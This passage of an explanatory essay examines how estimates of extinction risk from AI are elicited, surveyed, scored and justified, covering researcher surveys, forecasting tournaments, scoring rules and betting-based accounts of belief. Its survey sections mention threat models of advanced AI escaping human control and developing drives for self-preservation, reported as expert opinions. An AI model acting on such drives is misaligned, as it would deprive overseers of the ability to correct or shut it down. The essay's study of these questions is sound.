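The first answer in percentages, 5%, is 750,000 times as high as the first answer in odds, 1 in 15 million. With eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million deaths in expectation, compared with about 530 for the answer in odds.

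The experiment changed both the answer format and the examples, so it doesn't show which mattered. People may think of percentages as numbers between 1 and 99, which makes 1% feel like the lowest reasonable answer. Examples such as lightning and the presidency may also have lowered the answers. One commenter proposed separating the effects by giving some people the rare examples as percentages and others odds with common examples, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five.

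It also doesn't show which answer is closer to the truth. If people have no stable opinion, neither format can measure one. Another survey of the US public, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, found a median of around 15% for extinction from AI by 2100, although the most common answer was about 1%. Public estimates of the same risk have ranged from 15% to 1 in 30 million.

The problem would be more serious if experts were equally sensitive to the format. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect in the tournament, because experts mostly had opinions already and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The commenter who had raised the problem replied that a smaller effect could still be large, since the public's answers changed by a factor of almost a million. A factor of only 100 would reduce the AI experts' 3% to 0.03%. Asking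 experts in both formats would test how much the format affects them.

### The surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed far more people but asked much less of each. Since 2016, it has run several surveys of researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. About 21% of those invited responded in 2016, 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023, when 2,778 people took part. AI Impacts published a further edition in September 2026, and the 2023 answers predate the agents and incidents of the past year.

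In 2023, AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions of a question about human extinction or a similarly bad, permanent loss of power.

| What the question asked about | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future advances in AI causing this outcome | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing it | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future advances in AI causing it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

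A total of 1,321 researchers answered the first version, which Kestin and Soares adapted for their Harvard audience. Losing control of advanced AI is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so the second version should get a lower answer than the first, but its median is twice as high. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the result resembles that of the forecasters who gave a diplomatic break a higher probability when the question mentioned an invasion of Poland.

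Adding a deadline of 100 years did not change the median. Perhaps most researchers think that if AI destroys humanity, it will do so within a century. They may also have given a rough number for "AI disaster" without thinking much about the date.

The means are well above the medians because a few high answers pull the mean up, as in the earlier pooling example. Suppose ten researchers answer 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 45% and 70%. The median is 5%, but the mean is 16.3%, about 70% of which comes from the two highest answers.

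Narayanan and Kapoor call non-response bias a serious weakness of these surveys. About 85% of the researchers invited in 2023 did not take part, and their opinions may have differed from those of the researchers who did. If the non-respondents had answered 2% on average, the mean for everyone invited would have fallen from 16.2% to about 4% (0.15 × 16.2 + 0.85 × 2). If they had answered 25%, it would have risen to about 24%. A lower mean is perhaps more plausible, since people who worry about a subject may be keener to answer questions about it, but a low response rate alone doesn't show which way the bias goes.

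### Tools or agents

A number alone doesn't explain why someone chose it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to find out by asking AI experts how far they agreed with nine statements. Field invited 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, and 111 responded.

The experts' answers formed two clusters. Some experts saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems won't have goals of their own, that people can always turn off a system that behaves badly, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Others saw advanced AI as an agent that could escape control, and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself.

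| Statement | Experts who agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| People can always turn off an AI that behaves badly | 35% |

At least 20% of the experts must have agreed both that people overstate the risks and that researchers should be concerned about them (77 + 43 − 100). These views are compatible, since someone can think that a 20% risk is a wild exaggeration and that a 1% risk is still a good reason for research. The superforecasters answered the question about money in roughly this way.

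The least concerned experts also knew the least about AI safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, though the concept is central to the argument that AI might seek power. Field concludes that people who want to communicate the risks should begin by explaining the basic concepts.

Ignorance could make people complacent, but the causation could also run the other way, since people who find a danger implausible have little reason to read about it. Thorstad knows the argument for instrumental convergence well and still gives one of the lowest estimates. The sample also included only about ten safety researchers. Most came from a single fellowship programme on AI safety, so they were likely to be both well informed and worried.

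### Why p(doom) lists mislead

Websites and news articles often list such numbers by name. These estimates reached a much larger audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His post has had more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and many people first learned that AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or far higher.

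Few of these numbers describe the same event. The table includes a forecast from Metaculus that Hadshar quotes.

| Source | Estimate | Outcome | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 10% | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | 2120 |
| Carlsmith in 2021 | 5% | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 |
| Tournament's AI experts | 3% | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 2100 |
| Metaculus | 1.9% | AI failure kills more than 95% of people | 2100 |
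| AI researchers in 2023 | 5% | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | None |
| Harvard audience before the talk | 40–60% | The same, if companies develop AI largely unimpeded | None |

One person could honestly give very different answers depending on the question. In an invented example, someone thinks there is an 80% chance of AGI by 2100 and, if it arrives, a 15% chance that humans permanently lose control by then. They think nearly everyone would die in one out of five such cases. Their estimate of extinction by 2100 is 0.8 × 0.15 × 0.2 = 2.4%, but their estimate of a permanent loss of control is 12%. The estimate for loss of control rises to 15% if they are asked to assume that AGI arrives, and might be 30% if they also assume that governments do nothing. On a list of estimates, this person could appear next to the sceptics or the pessimists.

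Some disagreements disappear when the estimates are converted to the same period. If Ord's 10% were spread evenly over a century, the risk in the first 50 years would be 1 − √0.9, or 5.1%, which is the same as the product of the probabilities Carlsmith gives his premises. But the risk may not be spread evenly. Someone who expects AGI in the 2030s would put most of the century's risk before 2070, and Ord's 10% would then mean a much higher risk by that date than Carlsmith's 5%.

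Other disagreements are too large for any plausible difference in definition, date or wording to explain. Field contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who gives a 99% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who considers the chance effectively zero.

### Who answers, and which numbers they have already seen

The participants in every group surveyed were partly self-selected. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Existential risk is a major concern in that movement, so the experts may have been more worried than others with similar qualifications. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute announcement says that spending months debating existential risk with strangers is an odd choice for a busy academic. Those who agreed may have been unusually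 open to strange ideas. Superforecasters were used to tournaments, so taking part was a more ordinary choice for them.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the bias raises estimates in most groups. People often go into AI research because they believe AI can change the world, and anyone who thinks a technology is that powerful has reason to fear it. They say a high p(doom) has also become a way to show commitment in the AI safety community. They suspect that forecasting attracts people who already worry about existential risk.

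But there are biases in the other direction. Kestin and Soares point out that people who choose a career in AI may tend to think its dangers are manageable. Those who think it will probably kill everyone may refuse to work on it, so surveys of AI researchers would miss them. Nobody has measured how much these effects cancel out. A reader can correct for them only by guessing, and the correction could easily be larger than the original estimate.

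Tournament participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear war, which suggests that answers depend on more than knowledge of the subject. These participants might have had a reason that applied to all three risks, such as a low opinion of governments. They might also have been more pessimistic, or more willing to write down large numbers.

People also tend to stay close to numbers they have already seen, which psychologists call anchoring. The tournament's organisers gave participants earlier expert estimates where these existed, so its forecasts were not fully independent of earlier ones. Narayanan and Kapoor expect anchoring to get worse because the tournament's own medians are now public. Under reciprocal scoring, a participant earns more by guessing what others will say, and the easiest guess is the number everyone has read. If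 a future panel puts the risk of extinction from AI at 3%, its members may have remembered that number from 2022 rather than reached it through new evidence.

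## Whether forecasting records can test the estimates

One way to choose between two panels that disagree about the risk of extinction is to compare how well their members have forecast other things. No one can score a forecast of extinction by 2100 before that year, or at all if extinction happens. But the people who make these forecasts also make shorter-range ones about weapons, technology and politics, and some of those can now be scored.

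### Two ways to score a forecast

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast once people know the outcome. One example is the Brier score, (f − x)², where f is the forecast and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't. Schoenegger and colleagues used the Brier score to grade language models.

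The logarithmic score is −ln(f) if the event happens and −ln(1 − f) if it doesn't, where ln is the natural logarithm. Lower is also better for this score. The same 90% forecast scores 0.11 if the event happens and 2.30 if it doesn't.

Both rules are "proper", which means that forecasters expect the best score when they state their real credence. If an event has probability p, the expected Brier score of a forecast f is

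p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term is luck, which the forecaster can't change. The term before it is zero only when f equals p.

The Brier and logarithmic scoring rules treat rare events very differently. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it one in a million, and it happens. Their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.98 and almost exactly 1, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 13.8. A forecaster who had said zero would get an infinitely bad logarithmic score, and no later success could make up for it.

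The difference between two forecasters' logarithmic scores is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. Here the first forecaster gave the event 10,000 times the probability that the second did, so the difference is 9.2, the natural logarithm of 10,000. Adding up logarithmic scores over many questions is therefore a way of updating on which forecaster to trust.

### Forecasts that ran for 25 years

Few old long-range forecasts can be scored. Open Philanthropy found that many were too vague to assess, and that the information needed to check a precise forecast may be unreliable or missing decades later.

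In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues used questions Tetlock had put to specialists and generalists in 1988 and 1997. The questions asked whether particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, or whether their borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The last outcomes became known in 2022. The researchers chose subjects that change slowly to give the forecasters a fair chance. Over 25 years, the event happened for 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions.

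| Average Brier score | Experts | Non-experts | Always giving the overall frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 | about 0.08 |
| Border changes | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.128 |

Both groups did better than someone who knew only how often such events would happen, which nobody could have known at the time. The nuclear experts did best. Their average 25-year forecasts were 71% for Pakistan, 72% for North Korea and 75% for India, all of which went on to test weapons. The non-experts' averages for the same countries were between 51% and 54%. The experts' biggest mistake was their 52% forecast for Iran.

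In a follow-up commentary, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), the same researchers measured the chance that a randomly chosen country that changed had received a higher forecast than one that didn't. Guessing would score 0.5. The nuclear experts' score fell only from 0.98 for 5-year forecasts to 0.97 for 25-year ones. For forecasts about borders, the score fell from 0.86 to 0.75, and expertise made no clear difference.

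The commentary attributes this to how regular the causes are. Specialists can learn what technology and motives a country needs to build a bomb, but borders change for many local reasons. Forecasts of an AI takeover are at a disadvantage because there are no past takeovers from which specialists could learn the conditions.

The study is also small, with 13 participants in 1988 and 34 in 1997, who spent about a minute on each country. For existential risk, the most serious limitation is the answer scale, which went up in steps of ten percentage points. Participants were told to answer zero if they thought a probability was closer to zero than to 10%, and 65% of all answers were zero. The study therefore can't show whether people can distinguish a probability of 1% from one in a million, although it does show that they can distinguish between countries as different as Pakistan and Sweden when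 forecasting 25 years ahead.

In 1997, participants also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. For the next 25 years, the proliferation experts' average was 11% and the other participants' was 18%, so the experts scored better when no such attack happened. But the two groups' averages for the next 100 years were nearly the same, at 40% and 42%, so the experts' better record doesn't help in choosing a forecast for 2097.

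The better record also depended on how history turned out. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if somebody had used a nuclear weapon before 2007, the experts' logarithmic score would have been 3.21 and the others' 2.63, which would have reversed the ranking. They recommend the logarithmic score for extreme risks because it gives forecasters a strong reason not to dismiss such risks.

### How the tournament's early questions turned out

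The 2022 tournament on existential risk asked 172 questions, and 38 had answers by mid-2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both superforecasters and experts badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the outcomes that occurred on three language model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems performed at gold-medal level in July 2025.

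| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Multiplying the ratios between the two columns would favour the experts by about 65 to 1 if the four results were independent. But all four happened largely because language models improved faster than people expected, so the combined evidence is much weaker than that. The Olympiad alone gives a ratio of 3.7 to 1. Even that is evidence about who understood the pace of AI progress, and someone who predicts the pace correctly can still misjudge the danger.

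Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

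Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring at about the tournament's 3rd percentile. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts.

Individual participants failed to beat two very simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or trends that continued. This is a reason for caution about any record built on such questions. Predicting no change would also produce a perfect record on human extinction for as long as people survived.

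The institute also compared each person's accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Using only the most accurate forecasters' estimates would therefore give much the same answer about extinction as using everyone's.

This is weak evidence that short-range skill has no bearing on the subject, because 38 questions may be too few to measure skill well. According to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, by a participant in the project that first identified superforecasters, it takes about 100 different questions to separate consistently accurate people from lucky ones. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts put the probability at 9% and the superforecasters at 1%.

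### A forecaster who never goes below 1%

Asking forecasters more questions might not help test their estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecasting record can't be used to identify someone who exaggerates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, and events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F knows every probability and reports it. G does the same, except that G reports any probability below 1% as 1%, even if it is one in a million.

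F is the better forecaster, but F and the other forecaster would each have to answer about 100 million questions under the logarithmic rule, or about a trillion under the Brier rule, for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better score. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that this kind of exaggeration is "simply empirically undetectable".

The test needs so many questions because F and G differ on only 1% of them, and only slightly. If G's floor is ε, which is 0.01 here, F's average advantage per question is about ε²/4, or 0.000025, under the logarithmic rule and about ε³/3, or 0.0000003, under the Brier rule. Luck also makes each forecaster's score vary a great deal, with a variance of around 0.1 per question. The number of questions needed is roughly the variance divided by the square of the advantage, so it grows as 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic rule and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier rule.

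This calculation assumes that F and G forecast different events, so F might score worse only because F's events were harder to predict. If they answer the same questions, they give identical answers to 99% of them, and luck on those questions affects both scores equally. The comparison then depends on the variance of the difference between their scores, which is far smaller.

The essay does not work out this case, but its assumptions are enough to do so. For the logarithmic rule, the variance of the gap is also about ε²/4. A 95% chance of F winning requires the average advantage to be 1.645 standard deviations above zero, so the number of questions is about

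1.645² × (ε²/4) / (ε²/4)² = 2.7 × 4/ε² = 108,000.

The same method gives about 80,000 for the Brier rule. If every event has a true probability below 1%, none of the questions is wasted, and both numbers fall by another factor of 100.

| Questions needed to expose G | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions (the essay's case) | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Shared questions | about 110,000 | about 80,000 |
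| Shared questions, all with true probabilities below 1% | about 1,100 | about 800 |

The last two rows are a recalculation that does not appear in the essay. They are approximate because they treat the total gap as normally distributed, but they show that most of the difficulty came from giving the forecasters different questions and including so many events on which they agreed.

Testing the disagreements that matter would take fewer than 1,000 questions. In this thought experiment, the events below 1% have an average probability of 0.5%, so G usually exaggerates by a factor of only about two. Narayanan and Kapoor are more interested in choosing between a forecaster who says 1% and one who says one in a million.

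Suppose the first forecaster answers "1%" and the second "one in a million" to each of 300 independent questions, and none of the events happens. The chance of that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, if the first forecaster is right and 99.97% if the second is, so the record favours "one in a million" by about 20 to 1. If exactly one event had happened, the record would favour "1%" by about 500 to 1. This arithmetic is also not in the essay.

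Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the logarithmic rule penalizes underestimates of rare events so severely that a forecaster unsure of a risk would do best to report the higher end of the range. If a forecaster thinks a risk is equally likely to be 0.0001%, 0.01% or 1%, the best forecast under either scoring rule is the mean, 0.34%, which is 34 times the middle value.

According to a footnote in the essay, the rules reward reporting the mean, but the median may be closer to what people intuitively call a "true belief". For a decision about a catastrophe, though, the mean is the right number, as in the earlier example of a risk equally likely to be 0.1% or 20%, so the rules reward an accurate report of the forecaster's credence.

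### Finding questions that resemble extinction

Forecasts of extinction itself will never provide those 300 answers. Humanity's survival to 2100 would favour the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction caused by AI over the AI experts' 3% by only 1.03 to 1 (0.9962/0.97). Reaching 20 to 1 would take about 112 independent questions with the same two forecasts and no catastrophe in any of them.

It is hard to make forecasting questions independent. Someone could ask whether each of 300 companies will suffer a disastrous AI failure next year, but if most of them use the same few models, the answers will tend to be the same. Three hundred companies without a failure might then provide little more evidence than one.

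A forecasting record can also test an estimate only if both involve the same kind of knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe the prediction, because skill at forecasting elections has no obvious connection with aliens. They make the same argument about extinction from AI, which they consider too unlike anything people have forecast before.

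Questions about rare disasters would resemble questions about existential risk more closely than election questions do. A tournament could include questions about dam failures, accidental releases from laboratories and cyberattacks that kill people, and collect several hundred answers in a few years. The answers would show whether a forecaster habitually writes 1% when the risk is one in a million. They would be much weaker evidence of whether the forecaster understands AI, since someone could be excellent on dams and still misjudge how a superintelligent system would behave. The recalculation therefore shows that exaggeration can be detected, but it does little to show that accuracy on these questions carries over to existential risk.

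Researchers can already test forecasts of rare events when there are many similar trials. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how often a language model will receive a request that is unusually likely to produce a particular output, even when an evaluation of 100 to 1,000 requests would probably contain none. The estimates had an average error of about 0.8 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for a more standard statistical method. Developers can check such forecasts because a deployed model answers a very large number of requests.

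### Scoring forecasters against one another

For dates after 2030, the tournament's organisers used reciprocal scoring, which does not require waiting for the outcome. Forecasters are split into two groups, and each person earns more the closer their forecast is to the other group's median. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021), a preprint that had not been peer reviewed, sets out the theory and two tests.

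They illustrate the idea with Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if they all agree. They would say zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, and 500 million after serious work. They could win by agreeing on any of these numbers, including zero. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the work, they can win only by forecasting 500 million, so they have to do the work too.

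A forecaster may leave out something important because the other group may not know it. Karger and colleagues therefore suggest large teams that share information. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Friends in opposite groups could also agree on their answers in advance, so Karger and colleagues recommend keeping the teams anonymous.

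In the first test, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities about four weeks ahead, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. The researchers randomly assigned them to compete for prizes based on the true outcomes, for prizes based on a superforecaster panel's answers, or for a prize draw that ignored accuracy. The table shows each group's median error in standard deviations from the prize-draw group's average, so more negative numbers are better.

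| Basis of the prize | Central forecasts | Full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| True outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters' answers | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Prize draw | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Reciprocal scoring did as well as ordinary scoring on the main measure and slightly worse on the one that included people's uncertainty. In the second test, two teams of a dozen strong forecasters estimated how 13 policies or packages of policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The researchers say the resulting recommendations look good in hindsight, but nobody can observe how many people would have died under a policy the government didn't adopt.

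In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose using such methods for existential risk. They also propose asking forecasters to predict one another's opinions about which questions are informative and which measures would reduce the danger. They argue that even modest improvements, limited to planning one to five years ahead, could save a massive number of lives in expectation.

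The first test is good evidence that the method makes people try harder on questions they can research. Whether it works for extinction depends on two assumptions in the preprint's model, that each forecaster receives information that is right on average and that more effort makes this information more precise. If everyone's information is wrong in the same direction, more effort brings them closer to the same wrong answer, and they all score well.

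Another assumption in the model is that forecasters have only their own information to go on when they guess what others will say. The best forecast is a weighted average of what a person believes and what they expect others to answer. Under this assumption the two are the same, but they differ when people know that they disagree. Someone who believes the risk is 20%, expects the others to average 1%, and cares equally about being right and matching them should report 10.5%. If they care only about the prize for matching, they should report 1%.

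The Forecasting Research Institute reported that, in the 2022 tournament, the participants who were best at predicting other people's views also gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction. This could mean that good judges of opinion are also good judges of risk. But most participants gave low estimates, so people with typical views may have found it easier to guess what others thought.

### Asking for very small probabilities

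All these tests depend on people being able to express small probabilities. The median answer in the public survey moved from 5% to 1 in 15 million after the format and examples changed, which suggests that many people can't. In its 2025 account of the resolved questions, the Forecasting Research Institute listed better methods for low-probability forecasts among its forthcoming work.

A reader of the tournament's results commented on that research goal, *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, and suggested asking for comparisons. As an invented example, a forecaster might say whether extinction is more or less likely than ten heads in a row from a fair coin (1 in 1,024), and then compare it with twenty heads (about one in a million). Most people can rank two events more easily than choose between 0.1% and 0.0001%.

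People tend to judge an outcome less likely after learning the separate probability of each way it could happen, which psychologists call the unlikelihood effect. If ten routes that can't happen together have a 5% chance each, the total is 50%, but a reader who sees ten small numbers may call the outcome improbable. In the experiments on causes of death, however, naming the causes raised the students' estimates, perhaps because the students supplied their own probabilities.

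Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, reanalysed the original experiments and found that a small subset of people who gave extremely low answers produced much of the effect. They suspected that these people had misunderstood the probabilities shown to them.

A few confused respondents could distort a survey of existential risk in the same way, especially if the analyst combines the answers with a geometric mean. The commenter on the institute's research goal proposed testing how well the tournament's participants handle small probabilities, then recalculating the results after removing the answers of those who do it badly or giving them less weight.

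## Whether the numbers mean anything

Removing confused answers from a survey helps only if the remaining answers measure something. There are no past human extinctions to count, so anyone who gives a probability of extinction has to say what the number describes. The standard answer comes from Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, and Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician, who linked belief to betting.

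### Belief as a betting price

Suppose someone would pay at most $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains tomorrow, and would also sell the ticket for $30. Under the betting definition, their credence in rain is 30%. This definition doesn't depend on how often it has rained before, so it also applies to events that have never happened.

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees one side a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that anyone whose betting prices break the rules of probability is open to one. In its simplest example, a person has a credence of 51% in a claim and 51% in its negation. They would pay $1.02 for a pair of bets that together pay exactly $1.

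The mistake is harder to spot when it involves several claims. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a storm will cause their city's first blackout next year, a 5% chance that a cyberattack will, and a 12% chance that one or the other will. The last number should be 15%. A bookmaker sells them a $100 ticket on the storm for $10 and one on the cyberattack for $5, and buys a $100 ticket on "either" from them for $12. The person is now $3 down.

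| Cause of the first blackout | Person collects | Person pays out | Total, with the $3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm | $100 | $100 | −$3 |
| Cyberattack | $100 | $100 | −$3 |
| Neither | $0 | $0 | −$3 |

If someone's credences break the rules of probability and they bet at the prices those credences imply, some set of bets guarantees them a loss. De Finetti called such credences incoherent. In 1955 two mathematicians independently proved the converse, that no finite set of bets guarantees a loss to someone whose prices obey the rules.

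Inconsistency better explains what is wrong with incoherence than the guaranteed loss does. The person in the example values two tickets at $15 together and a single ticket with exactly the same payouts at $12. That is a mistake even if they never bet, and Ramsey and de Finetti themselves saw incoherence this way. Losing money can't be the problem, because people can refuse to bet. The philosopher Alan Hájek adds that if the bookmaker had taken the other side of each bet, the same bad prices would have guaranteed the person a $3 profit, which he calls a "Czech book".

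Credences are harder to connect to bets when the event is extinction. A ticket that pays $100 if everyone dies is worthless whatever the buyer believes, because nobody could collect. A loan avoids this problem if the borrower has to repay it only if humanity survives to an agreed date. Ignoring interest, the fair repayment on a $100 loan is $100/(1 − p), where p is the credence in extinction by that date. That is $111.11 for a credence of 10% and $100.10 for a credence of 0.1%. Over several decades, interest would be much larger than the difference between these repayments, so betting is a poor way to measure a credence in extinction, although it helps to define one.

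Coherence also rules out very little. A person can coherently give extinction a 0.001% chance and survival 99.999%, or extinction 90% and survival 10%. *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability* quotes Philip Dawid and Maria Carla Galavotti, who complain that de Finetti made his view look arbitrary by saying that probability does not exist. They say researchers in several fields, including physics and forensic science, suspect that his view amounts to "anything goes".

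Bayesians usually answer that people's estimates will converge as they share evidence. This works for a coin that anyone can toss a thousand times, but two people whose estimates of extinction risk are very far apart would need much stronger evidence than they are likely to get. Testing for coherence can show that someone's credences are inconsistent, but it gives no reason to prefer one coherent person's estimate to another's.

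### Numbers against words

A more practical defence of numbers, which does not depend on betting, is that words like "unlikely" cover very different probabilities. Scott Alexander, in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, imagines a team of experts reporting that people are "very unlikely" to reach Mars by 2050. People are also very unlikely to reach Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by then, but Pluto would take extraordinary luck and Andromeda would take new laws of physics. Someone might call both a 5% chance and a 25% chance "unlikely", but a space agency would plan differently for each. Carlsmith gave numbers for his premises for much the same reason, so that people who disagreed could see where they differed from him.

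Intelligence agencies learned from experience that people can agree on a verbal estimate while disagreeing about the odds. In 1951 American analysts reported that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the CIA officials responsible, later recalled that he had meant odds of about 65-35 in favour of an attack. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase with him, their answers ranged from 20-80 to 80-20.

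Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, reported an exercise in which 23 NATO officers put percentages on phrases expressing probability. They largely agreed about "better than even" but disagreed widely about most of the others.

Words also make it hard to see a risk change. In late January 2022, President Biden called a Russian invasion of Ukraine a "distinct possibility". The phrase did not show whether the risk was growing. Forecasters on Metaculus had raised their estimate from 34% to 45% over the previous six weeks, and two weeks later they put it at 70%.

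Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to stop relying on these numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they recommend policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible", but one reader might take "negligible" to mean one in a thousand and another, one in a billion.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people misread numbers too. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, about a thousand times higher than the probability they would call techno-optimistic. In their view, experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. This often happens. But Khan's case is also a good argument for numbers, because if she had only called herself an optimist, nobody would have known how differently she used the word.

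Alexander defends probabilities like 23% against the common complaint that nobody can be that precise. He says that when superforecasters say 23%, the event happens closer to 23% of the time than 20%. That evidence comes from questions whose answers eventually became known, so it doesn't show that the extra digits in a p(doom) of 17.42% add any information.

### From impeachment to extinction

Alexander's strongest argument concerns Samotsvety, a group of highly successful forecasters. Suppose a client asks them whether a president will face impeachment, and they say 17%. Events they give a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time. Markets and other good forecasters would reach a similar number. Their estimate rises and falls with the news by amounts most people find reasonable. An oil trader who used it would do better in the long run than one who used some other number.

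Alexander thinks the natural name for a number like this is the chance of the event, but he offers "shmrobability" to anyone with a philosophical objection to that word. He gives shmrobabilities of 17% for impeachment, 66% for a Mars landing before 2050 and 20% for AI destroying all humans before 2100, and asks readers to treat each as a probability.

The 20% has none of the properties that made the 17% useful. Nobody can check whether extinctions with a 20% chance happen a fifth of the time. Good forecasters don't arrive at similar numbers; the tournament's superforecasters and AI experts differed by a factor of eight. Commentators disagreed about how far the 20% should move after the Hugging Face break-in, and no trader has made money from the estimate. The success of short-range forecasting therefore supports the claim that probabilities for unique events can be good, but it doesn't show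 that this one is.

Alexander accepts that people should hold their probabilities about AI more lightly than those about impeachment, but he thinks a probability is still the best way to express a lightly held opinion. He compares a fair coin, a coin biased in an unknown direction, and a mysterious process with two outcomes arbitrarily labelled heads and tails. The probability of heads is 50% in all three cases, although we know far more about the fair coin. A probability describes how likely each outcome is, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports it can ask.

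Scott Alexander also says that someone who knows nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should put the chance at 50%. Ben Chugg and Vaden Masrani criticize his treatment of 50% in *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, an episode of their podcast *Increments*. His treatment is certainly flawed, because the 50% in the example of the mysterious process comes from arbitrary labels, whereas extinction is not an arbitrary label. If the possible futures are extinction, survival with humans in control and survival without control, someone equally ignorant could just as well put the chance of extinction at one in three. Alexander doesn't need the claim, though, because he thinks everyone has some relevant knowledge, such as the fact that most technologies haven't destroyed the world.

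### What a government can justify

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using AI risk forecasts to restrict people. They don't object to the forecasts as academic work, and they accept that companies may find them useful.

1. A government should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. It must therefore be able to explain any probability it relies on.
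2. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by induction from past cases, by deduction from a reliable model, or by pointing to a good forecasting record.
3. Estimates of extinction from AI have none of these to support them.
4. They therefore cannot justify restrictions on AI development.

Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate deduction with a story in which Sherlock Holmes says he has exactly a two-thirds chance of catching a suspect. Holmes has worked out that the man is searching for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon, and everything else about the man's behaviour is predictable. Estimates of asteroid risk combine induction and deduction. Some people have tried to deduce how much computing power AGI would need from the number of computations in a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor call the assumptions tenuous and add that the answer would have no bearing on the risk of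 losing control of AGI.

They mainly have in mind a limit on releasing AI models for anyone to download and modify. The people and companies who benefit from such models would bear most of the burden, and could reasonably ask why.

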